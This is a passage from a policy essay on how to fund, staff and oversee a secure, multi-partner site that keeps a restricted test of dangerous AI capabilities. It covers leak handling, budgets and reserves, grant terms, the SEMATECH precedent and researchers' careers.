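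Since 2016, American trade-secret law has protected people who confidentially report a suspected breach of the law to officials or a lawyer. But dangerous research can be legal, so the agreement itself has to protect reports about it.

Staff on loan from a partner need more protection, because their employer could dismiss them for a disclosure that the host allows. Each partner should sign the same agreement and promise not to punish anyone who uses the disclosure channels in it.

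The host must still be able to act quickly against a real leak. It could immediately suspend someone's access to restricted material while continuing to pay them, then give written reasons within ten working days. The independent directors would see the evidence and decide whether the host could dismiss the person. If an employee had sent test answers to an unapproved outsider, the host could prove it to the directors without publishing anything sensitive.

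## Who pays, and how can the money last?

After a large partner leaves, independent directors can protect the host's purpose only if the host can still pay its bills. Most of those bills stay the same, because guards, locked rooms, isolated computers and vetted staff cost about as much for four partners as for six.

### A site that costs £6 million a year

Suppose a sixth partner joins the five that built the 400-question test, and each pays £1 million of the secure site's £6 million annual cost. If two later leave, the other four can pay £1.5 million each, or the host can keep their fees at £1 million and cover the £2 million gap from a reserve.

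| Partners | Fee that covers the full cost | Yearly gap if fees stay at £1m | How long a £4m reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £1m | None | n/a |
| 5 | £1.2m | £1m | 4 years |
| 4 | £1.5m | £2m | 2 years |
| 3 | £2m | £3m | 1 year 4 months |

Raising the fee can cause more partners to leave. A partner that thinks membership is worth £1.4 million a year will pay £1.2 million but not £1.5 million, and if it leaves, the remaining three owe £2 million each. The reserve gives the host two years to find new partners before anyone's fee goes up. If departing partners must give a year's notice and keep paying during it, the host has three years from the date of the first notice.

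Cutting costs is a poor substitute for full funding. If the building, its security and a core staff cost £4 million, and research projects cost another £2 million, four partners paying £1 million each can keep the site open but have nothing left for research.

The host also needs the reserve early, but a 10% surcharge on six fees would raise £600,000 a year and take almost seven years to reach £4 million. The partners would do better to ask a foundation for the whole reserve at the start.

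### Five sources of money

Partners' fees are one possible source of the £6 million. The best guide to other sources is what funders already pay for in AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that the institute runs with other governments, companies and foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes an older pool of company and philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures for that American grantmaker, which used to be called Open Philanthropy.

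| Source | Size | Speed | Duration | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | Usually up to £1m a project in the Alignment Project | About two months planned from deadline to decision | 4 to 6 months recommended when the institute pays directly | Monthly reports, a licence to publish, freedom-of-information law |
| Philanthropy | Up to $160m from Coefficient Giving | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases | Two and three years in two recent cases | Targets for growth, and dependence on one funder's priorities |
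| Company subscriptions | £1m a partner in the example | As long as the partners take to agree | Until partners give notice | Votes and access to results |
| Pooled fund | Just over $5m for 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's latest round | About a year from call to announcement | 6 to 24 months recommended in the Alignment Project | Each funder may add its own |
| Endowment | About £150m to pay £6m a year | Probably years to raise | Indefinite | Donors set them at the start |

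Philanthropic funding has grown fastest. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million (about £120 million), went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That amount would be enough to run the example site for 20 years.

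A host that relied on such a grant would depend on one foundation's view of the future. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they might change their minds. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution has no other funder yet but hopes to find several. Resolution also expects that large sums may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who made money on Anthropic's share sale. Such money would be less independent than it looks for a host that tests those companies' models, because a donor who still holds shares could lose money when a bad result delays a release.

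An endowment avoids repeated fundraising. If the host can safely withdraw 4% a year after inflation, it needs £150 million to spend £6 million a year for ever. To spend the same amount for only ten years, it needs about £51 million, assuming its investments earn 3% a year above inflation. The smaller fund seems a better fit for a field that changes quickly, though few donors will give even that much to an organisation with no track record.

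### The two pooled funds and their publication terms

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. The recipients are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

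In February the institute promised another round that summer. It now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A host counting on a second award would have had to look for other funding within months.

The Alignment Project has no single rule on publication. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder. Private investors, for instance, might want to protect commercial information. Recipients own what they produce and may deliver code or a prototype instead of a paper. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks how a team will publish its findings, share them with the people who need them or apply them, so a plan to give a result only to developers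 could qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Several of their projects could easily produce dual-use results. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The Forum does not say, on the fund's page or in the announcement, whether grantees must publish or whether it or its members may see results first. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles.

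Neither the AI Safety Fund nor the Alignment Project could pay to run a permanent site. At a running cost of £6 million a year, everything the AI Safety Fund has raised would last about 15 months, and the Alignment Project's full £27 million would last four and a half years. Both could pay for individual studies at a site that someone else keeps open.

Pooling is meant to reduce each donor's influence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that the money does not influence how the institute selects projects. But the institute's guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. In a restricted programme, one independent panel should score them instead, because outsiders cannot read the results to check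 whether a donor's preferences shaped them.

Some funders rule out restricted work. OpenAI expected the winners of an earlier grant programme to publish their results or otherwise make them public.

### What a British government grant can require

Britain's science department, DSIT, pays for some of the Alignment Project's grants under a standard agreement. The recipient keeps ownership of its work but gives the department a licence to use everything it produces during the grant, including the right to publish and sell it. The department would therefore have the right to publish a result that the host had restricted. Officials would presumably not publish answers about biological weapons, but a partner deciding whether to contribute its own secrets would have to rely on their restraint.

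The department must also answer freedom-of-information requests. The law has exemptions for national security and for information whose release would endanger people, but the department alone decides whether to claim them. The law covers only information that a public body holds or that others hold for it, so the host could show officials restricted files at the secure site instead of sending copies. It could also keep hazardous details out of its monthly reports, which the department may use for publicity.

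The financial terms would make it hard to build a reserve. The department normally reimburses each month's costs after the recipient has paid them. A recipient that spends £500,000 a month would need more than £1 million of its own money while it waited. The department can ask for advance payments back if the recipient has not spent or committed them by the end of March. Either side can end the agreement on 30 working days' notice, and the department can forbid the recipient from accepting another funder's money for the same work.

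The UK AI Security Institute says these terms are typically not negotiable, though other members of the coalition use their own agreements. A government that wanted a lasting restricted programme would need a different contract, which it has some freedom to write. For example, Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency.

### Focused research organisations

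A focused research organisation is a nonprofit team that pursues one defined goal for a limited time, usually about five years, with a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. The American scientists Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed the form in 2020 for tools and datasets that are too big for a university group and too unprofitable for a start-up. The form is appealing for restricted research because staff work full time on a shared product instead of competing for authorship of papers.

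It would suit building the 400-question test, or the software for running tests without showing the questions to a developer, because both jobs have a clear end. It would be much less suitable for the years of use that follow, when someone has to keep replacing leaked questions, testing new models and passing on warnings.

The Lean Focused Research Organization has the same difficulty, although its work is harmless. It began in 2023 with a five-year plan to improve Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Mathematicians and companies will still need somebody to maintain Lean after the five years, so the team also has to make the project self-sustaining.

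A closing date creates two further problems when the work is secret. Someone must take over the files and keep paying to guard them. Partners also have less reason to keep their promises near the end, because they have little future access to lose. The founders could reduce both problems by choosing a permanent host at the start to take over the files, and by transferring the partners' agreements to it along with the test.

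### SEMATECH: public money alongside members' fees

The United States has tried shared funding on a larger scale and for longer. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers that were losing sales to Japanese competitors founded a research consortium, SEMATECH. The government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together paid roughly as much. Each member's annual fee was 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

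The members soon found they did not want to share their most valuable manufacturing methods, so SEMATECH turned to helping the equipment makers that supplied them all. Some members thought the new work was worth less to them. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, which reduced the membership to eleven.

In 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to stop asking for federal money, and the subsidy ended in 1996, after the government had spent more than $800 million. The consortium later admitted foreign companies and survived for nearly two more decades, although New York State paid to attract some of its work.

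Economists disagreed about whether the subsidy had been necessary. In *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow estimated that chipmakers kept most of what they learned from production, but that a significant fraction spilled over to other companies. Such spillovers can justify public support.

*High Tech R&D Subsidies* compared two hypotheses about what SEMATECH did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership made companies pay for widely useful research that they would otherwise have neglected, so their total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, membership saved companies from repeating one another's work, so their spending should fall. The study estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the sharing hypothesis. However, *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the estimated fall as small and only marginally statistically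 significant.

Lower spending may be a good outcome. Suppose five AI developers each spend £3 million a year on similar tests of biological knowledge, and a consortium can produce one good test for £6 million. Total spending falls from £15 million to £6 million, and the main loss is the chance that one team would have caught another's mistake. The developers save £9 million, so they have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves. If a government pays half the cost, it saves them another £3 million and gets no extra research.

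Public money would achieve more if it paid for research on subjects that developers neglect, such as the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. A government could also match members' fees on the condition that members maintain their own safety budgets. That condition would be hard to enforce, since a company can relabel ordinary product work as safety.

### Judging work that few people can read

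A funder that counts papers would rate the secure site as a failure. Milestones are the simplest alternative. The Alignment Project ties payments to milestone reports and checks the final report against the outcomes agreed at the start. For the 400-question test, a milestone might be that two outside experts have confirmed every answer, which a funder could check from signed statements without seeing the answers. However, a team can reach every milestone for a test that nobody needs, and monthly targets discourage researchers from searches that may find nothing.

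A confidential panel can judge quality. Four specialists might spend a week at the site each year and publish a short verdict with their reservations. They should read the failures as well as the successes, and pick some of the results at random, because the team would naturally show them its best work. If MIRI had used such a panel, donors might have learned why its main private project failed. At the UK AI Security Institute, the expert who helps a team improve its proposal does not sit on the panel that assesses it. A secret programme needs this rule even more, because nobody outside can correct a reviewer who favours the team.

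Use by partners is the best evidence that the work matters, but a funder should ask what each figure leaves out.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Five of six partners ran the test on new models | They find it useful | Some may run it only to satisfy the funder |
| Developers repaired 12 of the 15 flaws that the site reported | Warnings lead to action | The site may be reporting trivial flaws |
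| A developer strengthened a safeguard after a poor score | The test changed a decision | The developer might have done so anyway |
| All six partners renewed | Membership is worth £1m to them | The benefit may be commercial |

The site's access records can confirm the first row. To check the third, the panel could ask to see the developer's plans from before the test. Even with this evidence, the funder will know much more about whether the companies value the work than about whether it has prevented any harm.

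### How researchers can keep a career

Researchers who spend five years on restricted work may have almost nothing to show their next employer. Higher pay helps recruit people despite this risk. Resolution offers well above what nonprofits and universities normally pay, though it will not match the company shares that frontier developers give their staff. Money does not solve the problem for a scientist who wants to return to a university, where committees judge candidates largely by their publications.

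Many restricted projects produce some work that is safe to publish. The team behind the weapons test could publish a better way to detect leaked questions, or use questions about cookery to study how often expert graders disagree. The host should set aside time for this. If it employs ten researchers at £120,000 each and gives them one day a week, the cost is £240,000 a year, or 4% of the budget. The review committee would have to clear these papers quickly, since another group could publish first during a long delay and take the credit.

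Researchers need references for their restricted work from people who have read it. Panel members could write letters that describe a candidate's originality and skill without giving technical details. An employer cannot check such a letter against the work, so it should come from someone the employer already trusts who has no stake in the host. References would help doctoral students less, because they normally need a thesis that their examiners, and later others, can read.

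Researchers may also get credit when their work is released later, though this can happen too late. Between 1970 and 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ developed the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. American researchers found the same ideas independently, published them from 1976 and became famous. GCHQ did not disclose its employees' work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

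A host can record who contributed to each result as the work is done and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. When the result becomes public, through the host or someone else, the researchers can prove what they had done and when. The host should then promptly confirm their contribution.

### Long commitments when AI changes quickly

A host needs several years of secure funding to recruit good people and earn partners' trust. But a funder that promises money for several years may pay for research that is no longer worth doing. ARIA cancelled its secure nonprofit because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, argues that rapid progress makes money today worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

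Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different parts of the budget. A line of research can become obsolete in months, but a secure building, vetted staff and a working agreement between competitors can also serve the next one. Funders can therefore commit to these core costs further ahead than to project costs.

In the example, the funders could guarantee the £4 million of core costs for the first two years and add another year at each annual review, so the host always has at least a year's warning before core funding ends. They would approve the £2 million for projects one year at a time. The next table compares this plan with two simpler ones, assuming the whole programme is found to be useless at the end of its second year.

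| Plan | Guaranteed at the start | Still owed when the work proves useless |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grants of £6m | £6m | Nothing |
| A fixed five-year grant | £30m | £18m |
| Core costs two years ahead, projects yearly | £10m | £4m |

If funders put the chance of this at 30%, their expected loss is £5.4 million with the fixed grant and £1.2 million with the staged one. One-year grants look cheapest, but the table doesn't account for researchers who would leave for a secure job, or partners who would hesitate to share secrets with a host that might close within a year.

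Resolution's $160 million grant is an example of staging. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions concern the organisation's ability to use the money and do not depend on its research findings.

A consortium should insist on the same neutrality, so that no developer can stop the next payment after a bad score. An independent panel should decide whether the host has met its conditions, based on whether the work serves its purpose rather than whether it follows the original plan. The panel could ask whether the test still distinguishes between current models and whether partners act on the scores. If the 400 questions have become too easy, the panel could release the next year's project money for a different kind of test.

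If the panel recommends closing the host altogether, the £4 million still owed for core costs would pay to wind it down in an orderly way. The staff would need notice, and someone would have to destroy the restricted files or move them to another secure site, because the answers in them could remain dangerous long after the last partner stops paying to protect them.
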